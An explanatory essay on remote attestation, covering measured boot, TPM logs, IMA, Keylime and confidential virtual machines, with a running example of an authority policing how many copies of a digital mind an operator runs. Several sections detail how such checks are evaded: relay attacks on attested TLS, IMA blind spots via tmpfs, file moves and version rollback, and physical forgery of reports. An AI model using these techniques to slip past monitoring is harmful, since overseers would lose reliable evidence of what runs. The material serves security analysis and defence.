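# Load-time measurement and runtime attestation: what each can certify about software once it is running

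## What attestation is, and the claims a verifier wants checked

Remote attestation is a protocol in which one computer, the attester, gives another signed evidence about its own software and hardware. The party that checks the evidence is the verifier. A bank's server might require such evidence and reject any machine that fails the check. The maker of a machine-learning model might withhold the decryption key until a customer's device shows that it runs the expected protective software. Both examples come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet.

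Most deployed systems collect this evidence when a machine loads its code, but the software may then run for months. How useful the evidence remains depends on what the verifier wants to know and whom it distrusts.

### Hashes, signatures and the quote

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one byte gives an unrelated hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct a different file that gives the same one. SHA-384, which AMD's server processors use for attestation, produces a 48-byte hash. A measurement is a hash of code, configuration or data that a machine takes so that someone can compare it later. The reference value is the hash that the verifier expects if the approved software is present.

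Someone has to compute that reference value in advance. This is awkward because the approved software must build identically, byte for byte, every time, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A timestamp left inside a program file is enough to prevent a match. SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, and it is confidential when the processor shields its memory from the host's operator.

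A digital signature shows who produced the evidence. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that the message has not changed since. On AMD's chips, the signing key derives from secrets that the factory fuses into the silicon, and AMD issues certificates that tie each key to a genuine processor.

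A signature alone would still let a dishonest operator save a good piece of evidence on Monday and present it again on Friday, after changing the software. The verifier therefore begins each exchange by choosing a fresh random number, called a nonce. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the random number to the attester.
2. The attester's hardware combines the number with the measurements it holds and signs the whole. The result is a quote.
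3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, checks that the number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with its reference values.

The random number, or nonce, shows that the hardware signed the quote after the verifier chose the number, but not when the machine took the measurements inside. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that generates values as it boots and stores them until it has a network connection and a nonce to sign them with, so a new quote can contain a hash that is months old. They also concede that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence, so a protocol can only narrow the time window to one the verifier will accept.

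The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly before anyone should believe the evidence. It usually includes more than the chip that signs. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the security documentation of an open-source attestation tool, separates the component that takes measurements from the component that certifies them. A common certifier is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that receives hashes from other software and signs them on request. The TPM cannot check that a hash describes what happened during start-up, so the trusted computing base also includes the firmware that computed the hash. According to Keylime's documentation, the trusted computing base for an ordinary virtual machine in a public cloud is the provider's entire infrastructure. SEV-SNP reduces this considerably, to AMD's manufacturing, keys and firmware, some standard cryptography,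 whoever houses the machine, and the workload's own code.

Asad and colleagues write that "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior". If an approved program contains a back door, the hardware will measure and sign it like any other program, and the hash will match.

### Why anyone would limit copies

Suppose an authority licenses twenty copies of a digital mind, and an operator runs them on its own machine. A digital mind here is any mind that exists as running software, including a brain emulation, which is a computer model of a human brain. Its mind file stores its structure and current state, and a host program loads and runs that file. The authority is elsewhere and wants to know both what the machine started with and what it is doing now.

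The case for such a limit starts with the low cost of copying software. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime, since digital minds can multiply as fast as someone can pay for hardware. If copying continues until a mind's wage only just covers the cost of running it, pay could fall below what a human needs to survive. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, raises a related worry that in a mixed population of emulations, the ones that copied themselves as much as possible might come to own everything, without any violence.

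Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, turn this into an argument for regulation, though "very tentatively". They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either give up one person, one vote in its present form or control the production. Mass production poses the same problem for a universal basic income, because the number of claimants could quickly outgrow any budget. They also argue for regulation to protect the new minds. Firms and states that create minds for profit may lack anything like a parent's sympathy, and could create minds whose lives go badly. On their view, two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, so an unlicensed copy of a mind would be another subject who can suffer.

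Not all of these grounds support a cap on the number of copies. A cap addresses the worries about votes and budgets fairly directly. The welfare argument requires knowing how each copy fares, which a count doesn't show, since all of twenty copies could be miserable.

Enforcing any of these rules would require checking computers that other people own. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers", since an owner could otherwise create, imprison or mistreat minds unseen. They imagine an inspector, itself a digital mind, that has full access to the machine, reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Attestation is much more limited, but it already exists, and it also doesn't require the operator to hand over the machine's contents.

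*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, and likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. Eckersley and Sandberg cautiously lean towards thinking that people can keep the computers secure. Their conclusion applies only partly to a copy limit, because property rights in processor time protect an owner against thieves, whereas a licensing authority also needs the machine to be secure against its owner.

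Regulators of today's AI face a milder version of the same problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that EU, US and UK rules have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent technical way to check them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives covert replication of models as a reason to want hardware guarantees against cloning.

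### Five claims that one quote seems to settle

An authority that receives a valid quote will be tempted to conclude that all is well with the licensed mind. That conclusion bundles together five claims:

1. Launch: the machine started the approved host program.
2. Loading: everything the machine has loaded since then also had approval.
3. Memory: the code in memory is still the code that the machine measured.
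4. Path: execution followed a permitted path through that code.
5. Mind file: the host program is running the licensed mind file and no other.

Hardware supports the launch claim better than the others. AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines both sign a hash of what is in memory when the virtual machine starts, and *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that these measurements cover only the initial state. In the running example, the operator could start exactly the approved host program and an hour later load an extra module that copies each mind's state into a second process, without changing the launch measurement.

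To catch the module, the machine has to measure code as it loads. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) does this by logging a hash of a file when a program accesses it. A complete log of approved files supports the loading claim but doesn't settle the memory claim, because a hash describes the bytes at one moment. The Keylime project warns that the log cannot guarantee even the current state of a file on disk, let alone a copy of it in memory. Security engineers call the interval in which something can change after a check and before its use the time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap, which can last for months if a host program runs that long.

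The path claim can fail even if the code never changes. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), a survey of defences for programs in execution, describes code-reuse attacks, in which an attacker uses a memory bug to overwrite, for example, the address to which a function should return. The processor then runs fragments of the legitimate program in an order its developers never intended. A hijacked host program might run its routine for saving a mind and then its routine for starting one, skipping the licence check between them, and so produce a twenty-first copy. Every hash would still match, because all the code that ran was approved. Detecting this takes control-flow attestation, which is signed evidence of the sequence of jumps, calls and returns that a program made.

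A machine could satisfy all of these claims and still run the wrong mind. The host program behaves like an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions it reads from a data file, so its hash is the same whichever mind file it opens. An operator could swap the licensed mind for a more profitable one without changing the code or exploiting a bug.

All five claims concern a single machine. No single quote can establish how many copies are running across all the machines the operator owns.

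### The word "runtime"

Much of what is called runtime attestation or runtime integrity is load-time hashing, repeated or done slightly later, and it never examines execution. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, defines "Runtime Attestation Evidence" as a hash of the application's code combined with the verifier's random number. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) reports a working prototype of runtime attestation for the small applications that control mobile radio networks, with a delay of only milliseconds. A passing result means that the software matches trusted reference files. The paper acknowledges that this is not the same as good behaviour, and that an attacker may leave the measured code unchanged and run malicious logic elsewhere.

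Widely used systems also rely on load-time measurement. According to *Attestable Audit*, confidential virtual machines typically leave runtime integrity to a kernel facility such as IMA, which hashes files. Keylime periodically checks each machine's boot log, IMA log and TPM registers. On phones, Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity let an app's server check that the right app started on an unmodified system. In *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*, Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) observe that these services provide only load-time measurements and do not check the app's integrity during execution. Ammar and colleagues complain of confused terminology even among specialists.

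Repeated hashing can still catch an unapproved file that arrived since the last round, and it provides evidence about the memory claim if the system hashes live memory instead of files on disk. To test whether a product addresses the path claim, a buyer can ask whether its evidence would change if an attack hijacked the program without altering any code. If it would not, the product provides no evidence about the path claim, however often it repeats the check.

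### The outsider and the operator

Two kinds of attacker might want to defeat these checks. One is an outsider who has no physical access to the machine and sends it crafted input to exploit a bug. Most research on evidence about execution assumes this kind of attacker. Joia Neto and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who has taken over parts of an application through memory corruption, while the hardware and the operating system's kernel remain trustworthy. Keylime assumes a stronger attacker, who has full control of the network and of the machine's files and memory, but it rules out attacks that modify the TPM itself. When the attacker is an outsider, the operator is on the verifier's side and will willingly secure the building and install updates.

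The other adversary is the operator. In the running example, the operator is the one with the motive, since each unlicensed copy provides extra labour for little more than the price of electricity and hardware. The operator chooses what software to start and can pause the machine, copy its disks or open its case. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many settings a device's owner must be unable to extract its signing keys, because anyone who has them can forge evidence. They add that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same device in someone else's hands.

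Confidential virtual machines protect against only part of what this adversary can do. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor, the software that creates and schedules virtual machines, as hostile, but it relies on whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the same company typically runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware in today's clouds, so it is trusted with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. This arrangement is sensible with a large cloud provider whose business depends on its customers' confidence, but poorly suited to cases where the authority is policing the party that holds the machine. Excluding physical attacks is nonetheless common. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models, also places them out of scope, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the hardware's location must be judged separately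 from the attestation.

The exclusion matters in practice because an operator with a signing key can put any measurement into a quote, which makes the evidence for all five claims worthless. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes an attacker who owns a machine of this kind, reads its protected memory by physical means and also takes the signing key on processors that keep it in main memory. Asad and colleagues describe a software attack that extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips through a chain of firmware flaws, which let the attackers forge reports for the affected parts.

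Ansari sorts adversaries by resources, from commercial firms through non-state groups to nation states. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof, following the model of international nuclear inspections. The licensing authority would then need machines that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and inspectors who visit often enough to find it.

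## Measuring software at launch and reading the result

Fairly mature technology lets an authority learn what software a remote machine started with. It comes from measured boot, which ordinary computers with a TPM support, and server processor makers have since built versions of it into their chips.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of firmware runs first and loads a larger one, which loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system's kernel. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. A tampered boot loader can't hide its hash, because the firmware sent it to the TPM before the boot loader ran. Nothing measures the first stage, so the verifier has to trust it.

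The TPM keeps these hashes in its Platform Configuration Registers. Software can't write a value into a register directly. It can only extend the register, which means that the chip hashes the old contents together with the new measurement and stores the result:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The output of H always has the same length, so one register can summarise any number of measurements.

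A toy example shows that the register's final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as on the measurements themselves. The example replaces H with the insecure formula new = (31 × old + m) mod 1000, where "mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits, and starts the register at 0. If the boot loader's measurement is 7 and the kernel's is 12, measuring the boot loader first sets the register to 7, and then measuring the kernel sets it to 31 × 7 + 12 = 229. In the opposite order, the register goes to 12 and then to 31 × 12 + 7 = 379.

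Nobody can tell from 229 alone what the machine measured, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of each measurement. The verifier replays the log, computes 229 from 7 and 12, and compares the result with the signed register. The log needs no protection, because an altered log would produce a different final value.

With the toy formula, an attacker could hide a tampered boot loader. If the loader's measurement were 8, the register would hold 8 before the loader ran. The loader could then submit 981 in place of the kernel's measurement, and since 31 × 8 + 981 = 1229, the register would again show 229. The verifier would then accept a false log listing 7 and 12. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute measurement that produces the expected register value.

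Measured boot records the software a computer starts but does not block any of it, even if it is malicious. Secure boot checks a digital signature on each stage and refuses to run code that lacks a valid one. A machine can use both. Secure boot alone is not much use to a remote verifier, because it produces no evidence and accepts any validly signed version, which may include an old one with known bugs.

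Launch evidence may not show whether secure boot was on. *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt et al., 2025) examines confidential virtual machines on the three largest public clouds. On Amazon's cloud, changing the secure boot settings did not change the launch measurement, because the firmware loads those settings after the measurement is complete. Google reports secure boot through its own monitoring tool, outside the signed hardware report.

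### What the processor hashes at launch

A TPM accepts whatever hashes the software sends it. Processors built for confidential computing measure the protected program or virtual machine themselves as they assemble it at launch, so the operator's software can't misreport what was loaded. The three main designs differ in what they hash.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system can't read. An ordinary program called the starter builds the enclave, and *SinClave* (2023) places the starter outside the trusted computing base. The starter issues a series of special instructions, and at each one the processor updates a SHA-256 hash called MRENCLAVE. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, set out what each instruction contributes:

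- ECREATE adds the size of the enclave and the size of the area that saves the processor's state during interruptions.
- EADD adds the position of a 4,096-byte page of memory, its type, and whether the program may read, write or execute it.
- EEXTEND adds the position and contents of 256 bytes, so hashing a whole page takes sixteen calls.
- EINIT adds the total length and closes the hash.

The contents of a page therefore affect MRENCLAVE only if the starter calls EEXTEND for it. *Enclave Operation*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, leaves that choice to the enclave's developer. An operator can't secretly exempt a page that the developer meant to measure, because leaving out the calls changes MRENCLAVE. But if the developer never measured a page, the operator can fill it with anything without changing MRENCLAVE.

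An SGX quote also contains MRSIGNER, a hash of the developer's public key. A verifier that checks only MRSIGNER accepts every enclave the developer has signed. That is convenient when software changes often, but it would be a poor choice for an authority that has approved one host program.

AMD's SEV-SNP measures a whole virtual machine. As Asad and colleagues describe, a separate security processor on the chip updates the launch digest once for each page of initial memory:

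new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

This is the extend operation with more fields. Loading the same pages at different addresses, or in a different order, produces a different digest. For a few pages, the security processor records the address but not the contents. One of these pages holds random keys that the chip generates for each launch. If the digest included those keys, nobody could calculate a reference value in advance.

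Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also protect whole virtual machines, and their launch hash is called MRTD. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the hypervisor adds each initial page through Intel's software module, which hashes the page's address and then its contents in blocks of 256 bytes. A final command closes MRTD so nothing can extend it further.

Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, note that a virtual machine's launch evidence normally reflects only the virtual firmware, the small program that begins the boot. Measured direct boot extends what the AMD digest covers. The hypervisor puts hashes of the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small file system used during startup) and the kernel's command line into a table inside the firmware. During boot, the firmware hashes each of the three and compares the results with the table. Since the table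 is part of the measured firmware, approving the digest also approves the kernel.

| Launch hash | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MRENCLAVE (SGX) | Enclave size; position, type and permissions of each initial page; contents measured with EEXTEND | Contents of pages added without EEXTEND; whether debug mode is on; anything the program reads later |
| Launch digest (SEV-SNP) | Contents, address, type, permissions and order of initial pages; the processor's starting state; with measured direct boot, also the kernel, initial RAM disk and command line | Contents of pages marked as unmeasured; the debug setting; disks mounted later; downloaded code |
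| MRTD (TDX) | Addresses and contents of initial pages, which normally hold the virtual firmware | The structures that control the virtual machine; its protected address tables; the kernel and later software, which have separate registers |

A licensing authority would need to check where the host program is stored. If it is an ordinary file on the virtual machine's disk, neither the AMD digest nor MRTD covers it directly, and a match shows only that the right firmware or kernel started. The AMD digest would cover the host program if it were packed into the initial RAM disk and the machine used measured direct boot.

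The calculation of these hashes is deterministic, so the twenty-first copy of the host program has the same launch hash as the first twenty. The hashes therefore can't show how many copies have been launched.

SEV-SNP can also refuse a launch, much as secure boot does. The virtual machine's owner signs an Identity Block, which contains the expected digest and policy. The security processor compares these with the actual digest and policy, stops the launch if they differ, and otherwise includes a hash of the owner's key in later reports. An authority could hold that key and accept any launch whose Identity Block it had signed. However, the block isn't tied to one launch, so an operator could reuse it to launch an extra copy. Eisoldt and colleagues also found that none of the three clouds let customers supply an Identity Block before launch.

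### Reading a quote

A valid signature establishes only that a genuine chip produced the report. The verifier still has to read it. Asad and colleagues describe the procedure for AMD's reports, which are about a kilobyte long, and its main checks are these:

1. Signature chain. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip, and the chip's key signs the report. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake for a downloaded one. It should also consult AMD's list of revoked certificates.
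2. Freshness. The report includes 64 bytes that the virtual machine fills in. The verifier checks that its random number is there.
3. Firmware version. The verifier rejects any version below the minimum it has set. The operator can't simply claim a newer one, because the chip derives a different signing key for each version, and the key for one version doesn't reveal the key for another.
4. Debug setting. The report's policy field must show that debugging is off. Debug mode gives the hypervisor access to memory that the processor would otherwise protect, and the launch digest can be identical either way.
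5. Reference value. The launch digest must match the hash of the approved software.

Skipping any one of these checks can make the others useless. A verifier that compared only the digest would accept an old report, or one from a virtual machine whose memory the operator can read and alter. The firmware check offers no protection if an attacker has extracted the root secret from a first-generation SEV-SNP chip, because the attacker can use that secret to derive the signing key for every firmware version.

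AMD's reports normally identify the individual chip as well. This would help a licensing authority, because it would otherwise be hard to tell whether twenty reports came from twenty chips or from one. Some cloud providers dislike having their chips identified, and AMD offers them an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the chip's identity. Amazon's cloud used this key when Eisoldt and colleagues studied it. An authority could require reports that identify the chip as a condition of the licence.

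Intel's TDX needs an extra step to produce a quote. The processor first creates a report that only software on the same machine can verify. An SGX enclave called the Quoting Enclave then checks the report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the quote includes MRTD, the platform's security version and a measurement of Intel's TDX module. The verifier makes the same kinds of checks as before, but it also depends on the security of SGX. An attacker who stole the Quoting Enclave's key could sign false quotes for TDX.

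An owner with physical access may not need to steal a key to forge attestation reports. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that drops chosen writes to a server's memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. An attacker can install the board in minutes. On TDX, the team used it to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports.

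### Hashes that outsiders cannot reproduce

Checking a measurement against a reference value assumes that the verifier knows which software the value represents. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) splits the calculation of this value into two functions: β builds the source code e into the file that the machine will run, and μ measures that file. The reference value is μ(β(e)). Anyone who has the source can compute it, provided that β produces an identical file every time. If the vendor keeps the source secret, an outsider can only compare the measured hash with a reference value that the vendor supplies.

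Eisoldt and colleagues found this problem in most of the services they examined. These were Microsoft's confidential containers and four kinds of confidential virtual machine, three using SEV-SNP (from Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and one using TDX (from Google). Only Amazon had published the source of its virtual firmware, so only Amazon's customers could rebuild the firmware and confirm the hash. But Amazon's measurement covered only that firmware. Amazon's tools also modified the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer could not retrieve the modified image to inspect it.

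Google's firmware was closed source, so its customers had to rely on reference values that Google published. On Microsoft's confidential virtual machines, a closed-source layer sat between the guest and the hardware. That layer requested a hardware report once, as the virtual machine loaded, and stored it. A customer who asked for the report received the stored copy, with no way to include a new random number. A virtual TPM could sign newer evidence, but it was part of the same closed layer. When the study appeared, Microsoft was developing an open-source replacement but had not yet deployed it.

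Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that all of these services require customers to trust the cloud provider, which confidential computing is supposed to make unnecessary. That is a fair criticism of the marketing, though how much it matters depends on whom the verifier distrusts. They accept that the cloud provider may be a neutral party when several companies pool data. An authority could similarly treat a large cloud as neutral if the operator only rents machines from it and the cloud has no stake in the number of copies. If the operator also wrote the firmware, the vendor's number would give the authority very little assurance.

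The authority could require the vendor to hand over the source in confidence and then rebuild the firmware from it, so the public wouldn't need to be able to reproduce the hash. Rebuilding takes longer than hashing. It took about a hundred times as long in Imamura's test, which used a small image for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, but the authority would have to do it only once for each release.

Apple has taken a more public approach with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. According to an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a transparency log, and its devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Apple could still publish a flawed build, but it couldn't give one customer a special build without leaving a public trace. A similar log of approved host programs would let outsiders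 check the authority's decisions.

An authority might also want licensed machines to check one another. Each would then need to include the other's reference value in its own data, but adding that value changes its own hash and makes the other's copy wrong. Correcting that copy changes the other's hash in turn, so the corrections never end. Chen and Zhang avoid this loop by having each SGX enclave store unfinished hashes of the others, taken just before a final block of data that all of them share. Each enclave can then finish the calculation itself. For a group of 85 enclaves, this takes 62 KB of extra memory in each. If every machine runs the same image, each can simply use its own hash as the reference value for the rest.

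### Quotes relayed from another machine

A quote can pass all of these checks and still come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this. TLS is the protocol that secures most web traffic, and it begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. In the common form of attested TLS, the server sends its quote during the handshake. The space in the quote for the virtual machine's own data contains a value tied to the session, such as a hash of the server's public key.

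Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report that this doesn't work reliably. They modelled seven ways of connecting the quote to the session, using the client's random numbers, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and various combinations. ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, found that all seven allow a relay. In the running example, suppose that machine A runs the approved host program and machine B runs a modified one:

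1. The authority tries to connect to A and sends a fresh random number. The connection actually ends at B.
2. B opens its own connection to A and passes the number on.
3. A returns a genuine quote that contains the number.
4. B forwards the quote. The authority finds nothing wrong with it and sends B whatever it meant for A, perhaps the key that unlocks a mind file.

In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Sardar (2026) traces the fault to the lack of any real link between the evidence and the TLS connection. Sardar adds that if the quote includes the server's public key, the attack works only when the matching private key has leaked, since otherwise B can't complete the handshake as A.

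The seriousness of the finding depends largely on how likely such a leak is. *TEE Anchor* treats designs as robust if the quote includes the server's certificate, and as weak only if it includes nothing but a random number. Sardar and colleagues reply, in effect, that software inside the virtual machine usually generates the private key, and a quote can't show whether it did so safely. For example, a cloned virtual machine might repeat an earlier key, or a faulty random number generator might produce one that an attacker can guess. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while signalling success. An operator who stands to gain from extra copies has good reason to look for such a weakness in the approved software.

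The problem affected real products. Cocos AI, which makes confidential-computing software, acknowledged the attack in February 2026, and the resulting public vulnerability entry has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay, and Sardar notes that the review used no formal methods. In early September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable. On 27 September 2026, the threat-intelligence service OffSeq published a notice that limits the problem to versions older than 1.16.0.

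Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the quote after the handshake, when it can include a value derived from secrets that only the two ends of the connection share. B has different secrets for each of its two connections, so A's quote would no longer match the authority's session. The developer Privasys has moved two of its products to this arrangement. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach, TLSLatch, in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary session key originated inside the protected virtual machine, holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds, and requires no changes to existing applications.

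*TEE Anchor* instead has the machine prove which organisation it belongs to. This proof counters relay attacks if the organisation is trustworthy and can keep physical attackers away from its machines. A licensing authority could use it to restrict licences to machines in approved data centres, but the authority would gain little from learning that a machine belongs to the operator it is trying to police.

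A relayed quote is still accurate about machine A, so the verifier should read any quote as a statement about the virtual machine that requested it, which may not be the one at the other end of the line. If AMD's keys and hardware are sound and every check in the procedure passes, a launch quote licenses exactly this sentence:

> A genuine AMD processor with acceptable firmware signed a report after the verifier chose its random number. The virtual machine described in the report had already started, with debugging off, from initial memory whose launch digest equals the reference value.

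## Recording code that is loaded after launch

When the launch hash is finalized, most of a server's software is still on a disk or on somebody else's website. Detecting the copying module from the running example therefore requires recording the code loaded after launch in a log that the operator can't edit without being detected.

### What arrives late

*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the problem with a web server that sells books. Its firmware, boot loader and kernel always start in the same order, so a chain of hashes can cover them. The kernel then loads drivers as kernel modules, pieces of code that join the running kernel. The web server program loads shared libraries and plug-ins, and a Java program loads the files that produce the shopping cart. Which files load, and in what order, depends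 on the server's settings and on what its users do. Hashing every file on the disk wouldn't show which files the programs use, since a command-line option or a link can direct a program to a different file from the one the verifier expects.

The launch hash can cover libraries and plug-ins if they are all packed into initial memory, but it can't cover software that arrives over the network after launch. Operators usually download containers (packages that bundle an application with its libraries) after the machine has started, and a security update may not even exist at launch. Generated code is harder still to measure. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine instructions while the program runs, so the instructions never exist as a file. They can also differ between runs, so the verifier has no reference value to compare them with.

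### How IMA keeps its log

Sailer and colleagues, who worked at IBM, extended measured boot to running systems by adding about 4,000 lines of code to Linux. Linux still includes a descendant of their Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program or library is about to run for the first time, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It hashes the whole file.
2. It adds the hash to an ordered list in the kernel's memory.
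3. It extends a TPM register with the hash.
4. It lets the file run.

As in measured boot, the register changes before the new code runs. A malicious program may be able to rewrite the list, which sits in ordinary memory, but it can't make the register match the altered list.

The toy formula from the account of measured boot, new = (31 × old + m) mod 1000, can show how a verifier uses the log. Suppose that the register starts at 0 and a licensed machine returns three entries:

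| File | Hash | Register afterwards | On the allowlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host program | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| Mathematics library | 208 | 603 | Yes |
| Copying module | 96 | 789 | No |

The signed quote gives the register's value as 789. The verifier replays the three hashes, also gets 789, and concludes that the log is complete and in its original order. It then looks up each hash on its allowlist, which contains the reference value of every file it accepts. The copying module's hash isn't on the list, so the verifier rejects the machine.

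If the operator deletes the third entry before sending the log, replaying the other two gives 603, which doesn't match the quote. Replacing 96 with an approved hash, say 310, also fails, because 31 × 603 + 310 = 19,003 and the replay would end at 3.

*TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for catching cheats in online games, tested this kind of tampering on an ordinary desktop computer. Games are a useful comparison because the suspected cheater owns the machine. The server rejected all 100 sessions with a truncated log and all 100 with a duplicated log. This is expected from the mathematics, so the result mainly shows that the implementation has no obvious mistakes.

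The logs were manageable in 2004, when Sailer and colleagues counted about 250 entries on a typical web server and no more than 500 on a workstation that one of them used for writing, programming and browsing. An earlier system called Terra hashed disk blocks instead of files and produced about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte partition. A verifier would struggle to interpret a changed block, but it can investigate an unfamiliar file hash because the log lists the file's name beside it.

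IMA can also hash configuration files, since the verifier can know in advance what they should contain. Hashing customers' requests or a database of orders would be pointless, because no reference value exists for them. Scripts may also go unrecorded, since an interpreter can receive them as ordinary data.

Restarting a computer empties both the log and the register, so a clean log doesn't show what ran before the last restart. Suppose the authority checks a machine on Monday and again on Friday. The operator could load the copying module on Tuesday, make the twenty-first copy, restart on Thursday and pass Friday's check. Sailer and colleagues propose using a TPM counter that can only go up. The firmware increases it at every start, and the kernel records its value in the log. Friday's log must then begin with the entries in Monday's log. If it doesn't, the machine restarted in between, and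 the authority can't tell what it ran between Monday's check and the restart. Quotes from current TPMs include a count of restarts, which serves the same purpose.

### Keylime in practice

Keylime automates these checks for large numbers of machines. According to *PRA-TLS*, an agent on each machine collects the IMA log and a TPM quote, and a separate server evaluates them. SUSE (2025) documents how to set up Keylime on one of its Linux products.

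In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected violations in under a second and could then isolate a machine by revoking its network and disk keys. IMA caused no noticeable slowdown, even in a deliberately heavy test that compiled the Linux kernel. But Keylime reports a violation only after the file has started running. A second may be long enough to begin copying a mind, and revoking the keys doesn't erase a copy already made.

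Keeping the allowlist accurate is harder. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a machine fails if its log contains a file that doesn't match the allowlist. Ordinary software updates replace files, so an updated machine fails until someone adds the new hashes. Ruffin and colleagues studied Keylime in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (IEEE, 2025). *PRA-TLS* reports that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms in their experiments. Ruffin and colleagues also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. Generating the allowlist automatically reduces these problems, but the verifier still has to monitor the machines continuously.

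If every round of updates sets off a false alarm, a licensing authority's inspectors will start to ignore the alarms, and an operator will learn to load a forbidden module during an update, when it is least likely to be investigated.

Other gaps come from rules about what to skip. The example IMA policy in Keylime's documentation skips several special file systems, including tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. A program copied to tmpfs and run from there leaves no entry in IMA's measurement log.

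For speed, Sailer and colleagues also designed IMA so that the kernel records which files it has measured and hashes a file again only if it changes. In messages to the mailing list for Linux's integrity tools, Wang (2025), another researcher at Illinois, describes two ways to exploit this rule.

One way to evade detection is to first run a program from a directory that Keylime ignores. IMA logs the program, but Keylime disregards the entry. The attacker then moves the program to a directory that Keylime checks. IMA treats it as the same file and adds no new entry, so the program can keep running unnoticed until the next restart.

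The other way is to bring back an old version. Suppose version 1 of the host program has a bug that lets an operator skip the licence check, and the authority replaces it with version 2. The log now lists both versions, as it would on any properly updated machine. The operator then puts version 1 back in its original place and runs it. When Wang tested this kind of replacement, no third entry appeared in the log.

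Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, replied that developers had discussed measuring files again after a set period, but nobody had submitted the code. A restart is somewhat inconvenient, but it closes the gap by emptying the log, so that any later run of version 1 produces a new entry. The authority could therefore remove version 1 from its allowlist and require a restart after every security update.

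### Logs inside confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine can't rely on the host's TPM in the same way, because its messages to the chip would pass through the hypervisor, which the operator controls. Intel's TDX instead gives each virtual machine four runtime measurement registers in addition to MRTD. The guest, meaning the software inside the virtual machine, can extend these registers at any time but can't overwrite them. By convention, three cover the firmware's settings, the kernel and other parts of start-up, and the fourth is free for applications. A quote includes all four, so a verifier can replay the guest's log against them as in the three-entry example.

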